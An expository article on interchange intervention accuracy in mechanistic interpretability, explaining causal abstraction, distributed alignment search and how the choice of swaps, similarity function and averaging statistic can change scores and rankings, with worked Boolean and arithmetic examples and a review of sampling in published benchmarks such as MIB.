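# How the choice of interventions and the way of averaging shape interchange intervention scores

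## Interchange interventions and the accuracy score

In an interchange intervention, a researcher runs a neural network on one input, stores some of its internal values, and then runs it on a second input, replacing the corresponding values with the stored ones. The method comes from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which algorithm a trained network has learned. It is useful because a network may contain information that it doesn't use. Muratore and Mathis (2026) point out in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that a classifier trained on the internal values can show that a property is present there, but a causal claim needs an intervention. The usual score for a claim that a network implements an algorithm is the share of these experiments in which the network gives the answer the algorithm would give.

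### Causal models and alignments

A causal model consists of variables, each with a range of possible values, and a rule for each variable that sets its value from the values of the others. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition to treat neural networks and hand-written algorithms as the same kind of object. For example, one algorithm for the Boolean task y = (a and b) or c has three input variables (a, b and c), an intermediate variable x with the rule x = a and b, and an output variable y with the rule y = x or c. Running the model means fixing the inputs and applying the rules in order.

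Intervening on a variable means replacing its rule with a constant and leaving every other rule unchanged. Suppose all three inputs are false, so x and y are also false. Setting x to true makes y true, because the rule for y still depends on x. The inputs a and b stay false, since x has no effect on them.

A neural network fits the same definition. Its variables are its activations (the numbers that its units compute on a given input), and its weights determine the rules. Researchers call the network the low-level model and the proposed algorithm the high-level model. An alignment assigns a part of the network to each high-level variable and specifies how to translate the activations there into the variable's values. The translation is obvious for inputs and outputs, because the network's answer already reads as true or false. For an intermediate variable such as x, researchers have to guess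 which part of the network represents it and test the guess.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, on this task. They used 20,000 examples in which a, b and c each depended on whether two tokens of the prompt match, and the model reached 99.7% accuracy on test examples. They trained it only on inputs and correct answers, so nothing in the training required it to compute x. It could equally have computed u = a or c and v = b or c, and then y = u and v. That algorithm gives the same answer on all eight combinations of a, b and c, so testing the network's ordinary answers cannot distinguish the two algorithms.

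### One swap, step by step

Suppose we hypothesize that the activations at some site in the network, such as one layer at one token position, hold x. One way to test this is as follows.

1. Run the network on the source input, a = true, b = true, c = false, and store the activations at the site. In the algorithm x is true on this input.
2. Take as base input a = true, b = false, c = false. Left alone, the network and the algorithm both answer false.
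3. Run the network on the base input, write the stored activations over those at the site, and let the later layers finish the computation.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm: set x to true, keep c false, and read off y, which is now true.
5. Compare. The test succeeds if the network also answers true.

A single success proves little, because the network can give the predicted answer for a different reason. Suppose the network really uses the other algorithm and the site holds v, which is b or c. The source then supplies v = true and the base already has u = true, so the network answers true, as the algorithm with x predicts. A source with a = false, b = false and c = true exposes the mistake, because x is false and v is true. Swapping x into the same base should give the answer false, but a network that keeps v at the site answers true.

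Li and colleagues found a site in layer 7 of the fine-tuned GPT-2 where the results of swaps almost perfectly matched those of the algorithm that computes x. Partly on that evidence, they concluded that the model had learned the function in the form (a and b) or c.

### From exact agreement to a score

The strict version of the claim is exact causal abstraction. It holds when, for every input and every allowed intervention, the network's result after the intervention, translated into the algorithm's terms, equals the algorithm's result after the corresponding intervention. In practice, the allowed interventions are interchange interventions, and *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls this narrower relation interchange abstraction. The restriction arises because researchers build the translation for an intermediate variable x by taking the activations that some input produces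 and assigning them the value x has on that input. A vector of activations that no input produces has no assigned value of x, so there is nothing to compare it with.

For a tiny task, one can check every case. Geiger and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand so that it decides whether two pairs of shapes have the same relation, meaning that the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. Three shapes and four slots give 81 inputs, so there are 6,561 combinations of base and source when swapping one intermediate variable, and 531,441 when two variables take their values from two separate sources. The network's output agrees with the algorithm in every case, because the weights were chosen to ensure this.

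Trained networks rarely achieve exact abstraction, because a single disagreement with the algorithm rules it out. Training normally rewards right answers on ordinary inputs without constraining what happens when activations from one input are combined with those from another. A network that makes any mistakes on the task fails even without a real swap, because using the same input as base and source is also an interchange intervention, and it reproduces the network's ordinary answer. (Li and colleagues set aside the inputs that their model got wrong.) Even a network that answers every input correctly can disagree with the algorithm under swaps, as the Stanford AI Lab notes in an introductory post on the method.

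Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, therefore use a graded measure, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\sum_{\mathbf b,\mathbf s_1,\dots,\mathbf s_k\in\mathbf{Inputs}}\frac{1}{|\mathbf{Inputs}|^{k+1}}\Big[\tau\big(\mathrm{DII}(\mathcal L,\mathbf R,\{\mathbf s_j\},\{\mathbf Y_j\})(\mathbf b)\big)=\mathrm{II}(\mathcal H,\{\tau(\mathbf s_j)\},\{X_j\})(\tau(\mathbf b))\Big]$$

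𝓛 is the network, 𝓗 the algorithm and **b** the base input. Each swapped variable X_j has its own source input **s**_j and its own aligned part of the network, **Y**_j. The left side of the equation inside the brackets is the network's output on **b** after the swap. The right side is the algorithm's output after the matching swap, with τ translating the network's inputs and outputs into the algorithm's. **R** is a rotation, explained below; without one, the left side is the plain swap described in the steps above. The square bracket equals 1 if the two sides are equal and 0 otherwise. The fraction in front gives every combination of a base and k sources the same weight. For the Boolean task with x as the only swapped variable, and distinguishing inputs only by the truth values of a, b and c, the sum has 8 × 8 = 64 terms, each with weight 1/64.

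The bracket compares only outputs. Muratore and Mathis stress that the score uses only the algorithm's answer under the intervention, not its variables or causal graph. A site's score therefore rises whenever the model's answer matches the algorithm's, whatever the reason for the match.

### What DAS adds

Swapping whole neurons works only if the network stores the variable in separate neurons, and it may not. The same 2023 paper shows the problem on a network with two hidden units that computes "p and q". Its weights rotate the pair of inputs (1 for true, 0 for false) by 20 degrees, and it outputs true when the two hidden values add up to more than 1.8. The hidden values are about −0.34 and 0.94 on the base input (0, 1), and 0.60 and 1.28 on the source input (1, 1). Copying the first unit from source to base gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs false. The algorithm, with p set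 to true and q already true, gives true. The swap fails because p is spread over both hidden units. If the hidden values are rotated back by 20 degrees before the swap, the first coordinate is exactly p. Replacing that coordinate with its source value and rotating the result forward again gives 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88, so the network outputs true.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such rotations by gradient descent. After the researcher picks a layer and the number of dimensions to swap, DAS adjusts the rotation **R** until the network's answers after the swap match the algorithm's as closely as possible, while the network and the algorithm stay fixed. On a network trained for the equality task above, Geiger and colleagues reached an IIA of 100% with DAS, against 60% for the best alignment in a brute-force search over groups of neurons. The 100% is the best of three runs,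 measured on the data used to fit the rotation.

A search this flexible can also produce misleadingly high scores. When the same researchers applied DAS to random, untrained networks, small ones stayed at chance, but the score rose once the hidden layer was far larger than the input. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a subtler failure. Suppose a language model has an extra neuron that registers the gender of a sentence's subject and feeds into nothing. The model behaves exactly as it would without that neuron. But swapping activations along a direction halfway between this neuron and the one that controls whether the verb is singular or plural will make gender appear to determine the verb's number, because the swap reads from the first neuron and writes to the second. They also used DAS to find such features in trained models, for grammatical agreement and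 two-digit addition, and they conclude that agreement under intervention is necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient. A high score at a site chosen in advance seems to be better evidence than the same score at the end of a search.

### Resample ablation as the same operation

Other researchers ask which parts of a network produce a behaviour, without proposing an algorithm. They claim that a circuit, a subset of the network's components or connections, is enough to produce it. Resample ablation tests this claim by replacing the activations outside the circuit with those from another input. This is also an interchange intervention, with the circuit's complement as the swapped site, but the expected result is different. Swapping a site that is supposed to hold x should change the answer to whatever the algorithm gives for the source's x, whereas swapping a site that is supposed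 to be irrelevant should leave the base input's answer unchanged. Geiger and colleagues express the circuit claim in the same formal terms, using a high-level model with three variables: the input, the output, and a switch that records whether the rest of the network has been cut off. The circuit's faithfulness is a measure of how well the behaviour is preserved, and it too is usually an average over many swaps.

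### What the average runs over

The Boolean task is small enough to show how much the score depends on the choice of swaps. Of its 64 pairs of base and source, 32 have c true in the base, so the algorithm outputs true whatever x is. In another 20, the base and source have the same x. Swapping x changes the algorithm's output only in the remaining 12 pairs. The table gives scores for three candidate sites, each in a network that is always correct on ordinary inputs, on all 64 pairs and on those 12.

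| What the site holds | IIA over all 64 pairs | IIA over the 12 pairs that change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 100% | 100% |
| b or c, in a network that uses the other algorithm | 69% | 33% |
| nothing that affects the output | 81% | 0% |

A site that plays no part in the computation scores 81% on the full set, higher than a site that holds a real intermediate value of the wrong algorithm. On the 12 pairs where the swap should change the answer, the second site scores higher. The full set may still be defensible, since its other 52 pairs test whether a swap leaves the answer unchanged when it should.

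The formula above weights all combinations of inputs equally, but a language model has too many inputs to run them all, and researchers need not sample them evenly. Geiger and colleagues (2025) therefore write IIA as an average under an explicit probability distribution over interventions, which the researcher must supply. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, points out that changing the distribution changes the claim. In one of that paper's examples, each high-level variable is swapped with probability p, so a score at p = 0.1 certifies agreement under mild interference, and one at p = 0.5 under much heavier interference. The researcher therefore chooses which inputs to pair, which variables to swap, and whether to report the mean or the worst case. How much do these choices change the scores of real networks, and when do they change the conclusion about the algorithm?

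## Definitions: three choices inside every graded score

On the Boolean task, a site with no effect on the output scores 81% or 0%, depending on which pairs of base and source enter the average. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues give a general definition of approximate abstraction (their Definition 41) that brings such choices into the open. A researcher who wants a score has to supply three things:

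- a function Sim, which takes two complete states of the high-level model (a value for every variable) and returns a number
- a probability distribution ℙ over interventions
- a statistic 𝕊, such as the mean, which turns the resulting spread of numbers into a single one.

The score is then

$$\mathbb S_{I\sim\mathbb P}\Big[\mathrm{Sim}\big(\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal L_I)),\ \mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal H_{\omega(I)})\big)\Big]$$

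The network 𝓛 runs under an intervention I and ends in a complete state, which τ translates into values of the algorithm's variables. The map ω translates I into the matching intervention on the algorithm 𝓗. Sim compares the translated state with the state 𝓗 reaches, and 𝕊 summarises these comparisons over all the interventions that ℙ can produce.

Setting the input also counts as an intervention here, so one draw from ℙ fixes the base input, the sources and the variables to swap. Geiger and colleagues suggest that ℙ give weight only to interventions that set every input variable. Otherwise the default input, a placeholder that every model needs for formal reasons, would affect the score.

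If the score is above a cutoff η, the algorithm counts as an η-approximate abstraction of the network. This works when Sim measures agreement, but the paper also describes Sim as a distance. In its worked example Sim is an error, so the score has to be below the cutoff instead. The definition does not specify how high η should be.

### Familiar scores as special cases

IIA fixes two of the three choices, with match or no match between the outputs as Sim and the mean as 𝕊. Its formal definition leaves ℙ to the researcher, although the sentence that introduces it refers to the "proportion" of interchange interventions that agree, which implies the equal weights of the 2023 formula. Readers of an IIA score therefore still need to know how the researchers chose the swaps.

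The choice of ℙ can make the score uninformative. If ℙ puts all its weight on swaps in which the base and the sources are the same input, IIA equals ordinary accuracy, as Geiger and colleagues note. A network that answers every question correctly would then score 100% at every site, for every algorithm that solves the task.

The definition also allows a stricter comparison than IIA's. Sim receives complete states, so it could check whether both the algorithm's intermediate variables and its output have the right values after a swap.

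Several other measures have the same form. LIME explains a classifier's answer on one input by fitting a simple model to its answers on similar inputs. Its fidelity score uses a distance between outputs as Sim and equal weights on a chosen neighbourhood of inputs as ℙ. Causal scrubbing tests a circuit hypothesis by replacing the activations on every connection in the network. Connections outside the circuit get activations from random inputs, and connections inside it get activations from inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. Sim is again match or no match, and ℙ is the distribution that the random resampling produces. All three measures use the mean as 𝕊, but they differ a good deal in ℙ.

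Geiger and colleagues think this freedom is a strength. They argue that the right measure of faithfulness depends on the situation, and that for safety reasons some inputs may call for a perfectly faithful interpretation while others matter less. That seems right, but it means two scores with the same name are comparable only if the choices behind them are too.

Asiaee writes the choices out in a slightly different form. The error Z of one comparison lies between 0 and 1, an input X comes from a distribution 𝒟, an intervention I comes from a distribution Π, and

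$$F = 1-\mathbb E_{(X,I)\sim\mathcal D\times\Pi}[Z]$$

is the fidelity. The product 𝒟 × Π means that the input and the intervention are independent of each other. This works for swaps chosen at random. A rule such as "use only sources that change the answer" makes the choice of source depend on the base, so it needs a joint distribution.

For experiments that measure how much of a behaviour a component restores, Asiaee uses a different bounded score. The researcher takes some measure g of the behaviour, such as the gap between the network's scores for the right and the wrong answer, on a clean run, a corrupted run and a patched run. The recovery is

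$$\Delta=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{g_{\mathrm{patch}}-g_{\mathrm{corr}}}{g_{\mathrm{clean}}-g_{\mathrm{corr}}}\right)$$

Clipping can change the average. Suppose one patch recovers 1.6 times the clean behaviour and another recovers 0.4 of it. Without clipping, the two scores average 1.0, which looks like perfect recovery. With clipping, they average 0.7, because the first score is cut to 1.0 and no longer offsets the second patch's shortfall.

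### Four measures between the worst case and the mean

*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) worked through several ways of combining errors, for scientific models in general, six years before Definition 41. Its running example is El Niño, where a low-dimensional description of Pacific winds and sea temperatures approximately predicts measurements on a fine geographical grid.

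They start from a distance between two states of the high-level model. The researcher chooses this distance, because the right choice depends on what the model is for. A researcher who doesn't care about errors in one variable can give it a weight of zero. A context consists of everything outside the model that affects it. For a neural network, the base input is roughly the context.

Their simplest measure is the worst case. It takes every allowed low-level intervention and every context, and records the largest distance between what the low-level model does and what the high-level model predicts:

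$$d_\tau=\max_{I,\,u}\ d\big(\tau(\mathcal L(u,I)),\ \mathcal H(\tau_{\mathcal U}(u),\omega(I))\big)$$

Here u is the context and τ_𝒰 translates it into the high-level model's terms. The full definition uses the translation of contexts that gives the smallest result, but for a network the translation of inputs is normally fixed, so this step isn't needed. The high-level model is an approximate abstraction with error α if d_τ is at most α, and α = 0 means exact abstraction.

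If the contexts come with probabilities, Beckers and colleagues replace the maximum over contexts with an expectation, so the measure becomes the expected error under the worst intervention. They also define a variant for people who worry about serious errors but can tolerate small ones. This variant is the probability, again under the worst intervention, that the error is at least a fixed threshold β.

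All of these still range over every low-level intervention, and the authors doubt that this is always sensible. An abstraction is often meant to leave out rare low-level cases, just as the ideal gas law applies only to gases in equilibrium. We also often know our intervention only at the high level. For example, setting a room to 70°F normally doesn't include superheating one corner and freezing the rest to get that average. Someone who knows that the heater has a fan can say that fairly even temperatures are much more likely.

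They call this kind of knowledge an intervention distribution. For each high-level intervention, it assigns probabilities to low-level interventions, with positive probability on exactly those that translate into the high-level one. The corresponding measure averages the error over contexts and these low-level interventions, then takes the largest average across high-level interventions. So the strange ways of heating the room get little weight, but a thermostat setting at which the model fails badly still determines the result.

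Geiger and colleagues describe the 2019 paper incompletely. In a remark in their published paper, they mention only its maximum over low-level interventions. In the preprint, they also contrast that maximum with the use of probability distributions over interventions, which they credit to others. Someone who read only the remark would think the 2019 paper was purely a worst-case theory, but its last measure averages over everything except the choice of high-level intervention.

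The table illustrates these differences on the Boolean task, giving errors for the two wrong candidate sites. The high-level interventions are "set x to true" and "set x to false". Two of the eight source inputs give x = true and six give x = false, and each source counts as a separate low-level way of setting x. The error of a single swap is 1 if the outputs disagree and 0 if they agree, and all inputs are equally likely. A site that holds x has an error of 0% in every row.

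| How the errors combine | Site holds b or c, in a network that uses the other algorithm | Site has no effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Worst single swap | 100% | 100% |
| Mean over bases, worst source | 50% | 38% |
| Mean over bases and sources, worst value of x | 33% | 38% |
| Mean over everything (1 − IIA) | 31% | 19% |

The threshold measure has no row of its own because it equals the mean over bases under the worst source when every error is 0 or 1.

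In the table, the site with no effect does better than the other site under the worst source, worse under the worst value of x, and better again under IIA. Most of its IIA comes from the three quarters of swaps that set x to false, where it errs for only one base in eight. On the remaining quarter, which set x to true, it errs for three bases in eight.

The right site is perfect under every measure, so the choice of measure doesn't affect the conclusion that this site holds x. The choice becomes a problem when no candidate is perfect and a researcher reports the best one found.

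The general definition also cannot express the middle two rows of the table if 𝕊 takes only the pooled list of comparisons as input. With two interventions and two contexts, for example, one network might make an error in one context under each intervention, while another makes an error in both contexts under one intervention and in neither under the other. Both networks make two errors in four cases, so every statistic of the pooled list is the same. But the mean error under the worst intervention is 50% for the first network and 100% for the second. A researcher who wants anything between the plain mean and the plain maximum must therefore also decide how to group the cases.

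### Which interventions count at all

Taking a maximum requires no weights, but it does require a set of cases. Beckers and colleagues attach a set of allowed interventions to every causal model, partly because many low-level interventions have no high-level counterpart and partly because some are infeasible or of no interest. A worst case over interchange interventions is therefore the worst only within a limited set of interventions.

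They also argue for including interventions on several variables at once, since variables sometimes act together. For example, one model might compute the output y as "p and q", while in another y is always false. In a context where p and q are both false, setting only one of them to true leaves y false in both models. Setting both to true makes y true in the first model only.

How much that difference affects a mean score depends on how often joint swaps occur. Suppose there are two variables, each swapped independently with Asiaee's probability p, and a hypothesis fails on every joint swap and nowhere else. The same hypothesis about the same network then scores 99% at p = 0.1 and 75% at p = 0.5.

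### An example with rounded sums

Geiger and colleagues illustrate their definition with a small arithmetic example. The low-level model adds two whole numbers. The high-level model adds only multiples of ten, and τ rounds every number down to the nearest ten. (The paper writes the rounding with a percent sign, which in most programming languages gives the remainder. The high-level model has only multiples of ten, so rounding down must be the intended meaning, and the average error happens to be the same either way.)

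For 17 and 25, the low-level sum is 42, which rounds down to 40. The high-level model first rounds the addends down to 10 and 20 and gets 30, so the error is 10. For 12 and 25, the low-level sum of 37 rounds down to 30, and the high-level model also gets 30, so the error is 0. In general, the error is 10 if the last digits add up to 10 or more, and 0 otherwise.

The paper takes ℙ as uniform over the values of the two addends and gets a mean error of 4.5. No uniform distribution exists over all whole numbers, but the mean is 4.5 if the last digits are uniform and independent. In that case, 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits add up to at least 10, and 0.45 × 10 = 4.5.

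Depending on ℙ, the mean error can be anything from 0 to 10. If all last digits are below 5, two of them sum to at most 8, so the mean error is 0. If all are 5 or more, two of them sum to at least 10, so the mean error is 10. If a share w of the additions is of the second kind and the rest are of the first, the mean error is 10w. The second case can arise in practice, for example in a shop where every price ends in 9, and the high-level model would then be wrong about every pair of prices.

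Changing the statistic while keeping the original ℙ makes just as much difference. The mean error is 4.5, the maximum is 10, and the median is 0 because 55% of the additions have no error. The probability of an error of 10 or more is 45%.

The score also depends on the choice of Sim. If Sim only records whether the rounded sums match, the score is an accuracy of 55%. If Sim divides the error by the size of the sum, the score also depends on how large the numbers are. An error of 10 is a third of the rounded sum of 30 when adding 12 and 19, but about a third of one percent of the rounded sum of 3,010 when adding 1,007 and 2,008.

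### How far reweighting can move a mean

The same reasoning applies to any network. Divide the possible interventions into regions, such as swaps that should change the answer and swaps that shouldn't. Let region r have accuracy a_r and carry a share w_r of the total weight. The mean accuracy is

$$\bar a=\sum_r w_r\,a_r,\qquad w_r\ge 0,\quad \sum_r w_r=1$$

This is a weighted average of the regional accuracies, so it always lies between the lowest and the highest. It can take any value t in that range, for example when the best region has a share (t − a_min)/(a_max − a_min) of the weight and the worst region has the rest.

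The range depends on how finely one divides the interventions. At the finest level, each region is a single swap, and its accuracy is either 0 or 1. Any hypothesis with at least one success and one failure can then have any mean accuracy from 0% to 100%, depending on the distribution over swaps. Readers can therefore learn little from a mean unless they know which distribution produced it.

For two specific distributions there is a useful limit, though. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any set of cases. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they share no cases. If f(i) is the score of case i, then

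$$\big|\mathbb E_P[f]-\mathbb E_Q[f]\big|\ \le\ (f_{\max}-f_{\min})\cdot\mathrm{TV}(P,Q),\qquad \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_i|P(i)-Q(i)|$$

To see why, we can subtract f_min from every score, which makes the scores nonnegative and leaves the difference between the two means unchanged. The mean under P can then exceed the mean under Q only through the cases to which P gives more weight. The extra weight on those cases adds up to TV(P, Q), and each unit of it contributes at most f_max − f_min. The same argument works with P and Q exchanged. Accuracies lie between 0 and 1, so two mean accuracies differ by at most the total variation distance.

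The bound can be tight, as the Boolean task shows when we compare the average over all 64 pairs with the average over the 12 that change the answer. The distance between the two distributions is 52/64, or 0.81, and the score of the site with no effect on the output changes by exactly that much. The score changes by only 0.35 for the site that holds b or c, and not at all for the site that holds x.

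The bound helps most when two studies sample from overlapping sets of swaps and report how they sampled. If one study uses only sources that change the answer and another uses only sources that don't, the distance between their distributions is 1, and the bound rules nothing out. The bound also explains why researchers who want distributionally robust abstraction, meaning a low error under every distribution near the chosen one, have to specify how near those distributions are.

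A mean accuracy of exactly 100% does not depend on the weights, provided there are finitely many cases and each has positive weight. A single failure with weight p would lower the mean to at most 1 − p, so a perfect mean implies that every case succeeds. The worst-case accuracy is therefore 100% too, as is the mean under any other distribution over those cases. So once the set of allowed interventions is fixed, whether exact abstraction holds depends only on the network and the algorithm.

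If all last digits are below 5, the rounded-sum example has a perfect mean, but only because the additions that go wrong have no weight. A finite sample of swaps that all succeed is even weaker evidence, since it leaves most cases untested. Rounding can also hide a failure. One failure in the Boolean task's 64 pairs gives 98.4%, which a reader would notice, but one failure in the 531,441 combinations that Geiger and colleagues checked for their hand-built network would give 99.9998%, which most tables would print as 100%.

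### When the ranking of two hypotheses reverses

Researchers often use these scores to choose between hypotheses, so a change in the order matters more than a change in the level. Suppose hypothesis A has an accuracy of 1.0 on one region of inputs and 0.3 on another, while hypothesis B has 0.5 and 0.9. If the region where A is perfect has weight w, the means are

$$\bar a_A=0.3+0.7w,\qquad \bar a_B=0.9-0.4w$$

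A and B score equally when the region where A is perfect has weight w = 0.6/1.1, or about 55%. A scores higher above that weight, and B scores higher below it. At 70%, A scores 0.79 and B scores 0.62. At 50%, A scores 0.65 and B scores 0.70. If each is scored by its worst region instead, B scores higher at every weighting, with 0.5 against A's 0.3.

A cutoff gives another answer. If a hypothesis needs a mean of at least 0.75 to count as an approximate abstraction, A passes when w is at least about 64%, B passes when w is at most 37.5%, and neither passes in between.

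The worst-region score doesn't depend on the weights, but it does depend on how the researcher drew the regions. Suppose the region where A is perfect consists of two halves, and B is always right on one half and always wrong on the other. If the halves count as separate regions, B's worst accuracy is 0, and A wins with 0.3. If every region is a single swap, any hypothesis that fails on even one swap scores 0, including A and B. The worst-region score is informative only if the researcher had a reason for the division before anyone saw the results.

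Neither way of averaging tells us which hypothesis is true, and I don't think either should be expected to. 

A's scores support a narrower claim, that the network implements A's algorithm on the region where A is perfect. That claim holds under any reweighting within the region, but a mean of 0.79 over both regions does not show it.

Changing the distribution can reverse the ranking only if each hypothesis is more accurate than the other in some region. If A is at least as accurate as B in every region, A's mean is at least as high under every distribution. When each leads in one region, the point where the ranking flips depends on the size of the two leads. Here A leads by 0.5 in one region and B leads by 0.6 in the other, so their means are equal when the region that favours A has a share of 0.6/(0.5 + 0.6), or about 0.55, and A's mean is higher above that share.

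The ranking of the two wrong sites in the Boolean task also changes with the weights. On the 12 pairs that change the answer, the site that holds b or c scores 33% and the site with no effect scores 0%. On the other 52 pairs, they score 77% and 100% respectively. Weighting all 64 pairs equally gives the 12 pairs 19% of the weight, and the site with no effect ranks higher. The site that holds b or c ranks higher once the 12 pairs have more than 41% of the weight, as they would if a researcher sampled half of the swaps from pairs that change the answer.

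All these comparisons assume that both hypotheses face the same distribution. If they don't, even a hypothesis that is better in every region can score lower. Suppose hypothesis C has an accuracy of 0.95 on easy swaps and 0.50 on hard ones, while hypothesis D has 0.90 and 0.40. If one study tests C with 20% easy swaps, C's mean is 0.59. If another tests D with 80% easy swaps, D's mean is 0.80, so D looks better when only the published means are compared.

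## How published studies sample inputs and choose variables

Published studies rarely draw their swaps the same way. They differ in how they pair bases with sources, whether they drop inputs the network gets wrong, which variables they swap, and how many swaps should change the answer. The last choice is the first to consider because it determines how well a useless site scores.

### What a useless swap scores

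Suppose the task is y = a and b, where each bit is true half the time, and we claim that some site in the network holds a. Replacing the base's value of a with the source's changes the algorithm's answer only if b is true in the base and the two inputs have different values of a. Each condition holds half the time, so the answer changes in a quarter of the pairs. In the other three quarters it stays the same, so a site with no effect on the network's output scores 75%.

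If the swap should change the answer in a share π of the pairs, and the network answers every base correctly, a site that has no effect on the output scores 1 − π. That is 50% if the researcher balances the set so that the answer should change in half of the pairs, and 0% if it should change in all of them. In the earlier Boolean example, π = 12/64, which gives the 81%.

A site can be useless in other ways too. The table gives the scores for several kinds of swap on the same task.

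| What the swap does to the network's answer | All pairs | Half of the pairs should change | All pairs should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers a, as claimed | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Nothing | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| Makes it false every time | 75% | 67% | 50% |
| Replaces it with the source's answer | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Reverses it, whatever the source | 25% | 50% | 100% |

The fourth row shows the result of swapping a site that already holds the final answer. This swap fails only when the source's a is true and the two inputs have different values of b. The last row shows why it isn't enough to test only pairs whose answers should change, because on a yes/no task a swap that just breaks the original answer would get a perfect score.

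The score depends on the algorithm as well as the sampling. With "and", changing a doesn't change the answer when b is false. If the task were instead to say whether exactly one of a and b is true, every change in a would change the answer. With uniform bits, a site that has no effect on the output would then score 50% without any balancing.

### Where the pairs come from

The 2023 formula gives every combination of inputs equal weight. The DAS experiments could not do this because the equality network takes four random vectors as input, and there is no finite list of them. Geiger and colleagues sampled 640,000 examples to fit the rotation for each candidate algorithm and another 19,200 for testing. They balanced the examples so that "true" and "false" were correct equally often. A site that always forces the same answer therefore scores 50%, but the balancing doesn't directly control how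 many swaps should change the answer.

On their tasks this probably made little difference. In the equality task, changing one relation always changes the answer, so if each relation holds half the time, half the swaps should change it. Most scores in the network's third layer, where DAS found next to nothing, fit this, falling within a point or two of 50%. Their second task was similar. BERT, a language model, had to decide whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word, and a negation in the sentences reverses the correct answer.

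The sentence task also shows why sources often depend on the base. To test whether BERT stores the identity of a word, Geiger and colleagues needed to combine the premise of one example with a word from another. A pair such as "car" and "tree" has no clear entailment relation, so they sampled only words that are more general or more specific than the premise word. This is sensible, but it makes the intervention depend on the base, whereas the two are independent in Asiaee's definition of fidelity.

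In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) used Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to swap, to study Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The task was to say "yes" if a price lies between a lower and an upper bound and "no" otherwise. They drew the numbers uniformly between 0.00 and 9.99, and kept the two bounds 2.50 to 7.50 apart because Alpaca made too many errors at other distances. They compared four algorithms. The "left boundary" algorithm has one variable, for whether the price is above the lower bound. Another has a variable for each bound's comparison with the price. The third stores the midpoint of the two bounds, and the fourth stores both bounds together.

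The first two combine their checks with "and", so the problem from the start of this section applies to them. As a baseline, Wu and colleagues replaced the learned rotation with a random one. The scores were about 50% for the two boundary algorithms and about 60% for the other two. They attribute the difference to how often the intervention should flip the label.

As a rough check, we can calculate the score of a site that does nothing, assuming that the pairs are plain uniform draws as described. For the whole bracket, the score is 62% if Alpaca answers every base correctly, and 58% if it is right 85% of the time with errors spread evenly. Both are close to the measured 60%. For the left boundary, the same calculation gives 68% and 63%, well above the measured 50%. Either the pairs for the boundary algorithms were not plain uniform draws, or the random rotation disturbed the answers there.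 In either case, we need the measured floor that the paper reports, because we can't calculate it from the description of the sampling alone.

### Fixed counterfactuals in MIB

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) dealt with differences between studies in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, by assigning particular source inputs to every base in advance. All methods are therefore tested on the same swaps. Mueller and colleagues call these source inputs counterfactuals and argue that the choice of counterfactual largely defines the task. For example, a model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". If the counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, the test becomes whether the model prefers Mary to a random name, which differs from simply producing the right name.

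One part of MIB tests whether a method can find the site of a given variable, using counterfactuals chosen to separate variables that are easy to confuse. In the multiple-choice task, a prompt gives the colour of an object and four lettered options. The proposed algorithm finds the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. One kind of counterfactual changes the position of the right option, another replaces the letters, and a third does both.

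If only the position changes, swapping the position variable and swapping the answer letter lead to the same prediction, so only the other two kinds of source can distinguish the two variables. Suppose the right answer in the base is at B, and the source has different letters but the right answer in the same position. Swapping the position should leave the answer at B, while swapping the letter should produce the source's letter.

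For the position variable, a swap with no effect would score about 33% if the three kinds of source have equal weight, because one of them leaves the answer unchanged. For the letter, it would score close to 0%.

The addition task in MIB tests whether a model has a variable for carrying the one. Half of the sources are random, and Mueller and colleagues say that these should change the answer about half the time. They describe the rest as sources that "do not change" the carry variable, but in their example the base is 17 + 75 and the source is 11 + 71. The last digits sum to 12 in the base and 2 in the source, so the carry does change. They also say that these sources always require a different answer, so the "not" seems to be a mistake. If so, a swap that does nothing would score about 25%.

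In the example, removing the carry from 17 + 75 turns 92 into 82, which is also the source's answer (11 + 71). A site that holds the source's answer would therefore pass. If all the special pairs work like this one, such a site would score about 50% overall, because it would pass on those pairs and fail on nearly all of the random ones.

MIB also includes part of RAVEL, an earlier benchmark by Jing Huang and colleagues. RAVEL tests whether a method can isolate one attribute of an entity, such as the continent of a city, from its other attributes. Its original metric averages two scores. The first measures whether swapping the site for an attribute changes the answer to a question about that attribute, and the second measures whether answers about other attributes stay the same. A swap that does nothing fails the first test and passes the second. Replacing the city's entire representation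 does the reverse, so both get about 50%.

Mueller and colleagues balance the data itself instead. In their version, half of the base prompts ask about the swapped attribute and half about a different one. Half of the source prompts ask about an attribute other than the one in the base prompt, and the rest are random Wikipedia sentences that mention the city. Swapping the full vector gives average scores between 46% and 52% for the two language models they tested, about what one would expect from the argument above.

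### Pairs that change the variable, scored separately

Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026), in *PLOT*, object to mixing pairs that change the variable with pairs that leave it unchanged. They point out that a method that has found nothing can score perfectly on a test set made up mostly of the second kind. They name the DAS paper, the Alpaca paper and MIB as examples of mixing, and they build separate test sets. Their own method, PLOT, finds candidate sites without gradient descent by comparing the effects of swaps in the network with the effects of swaps in the algorithm.

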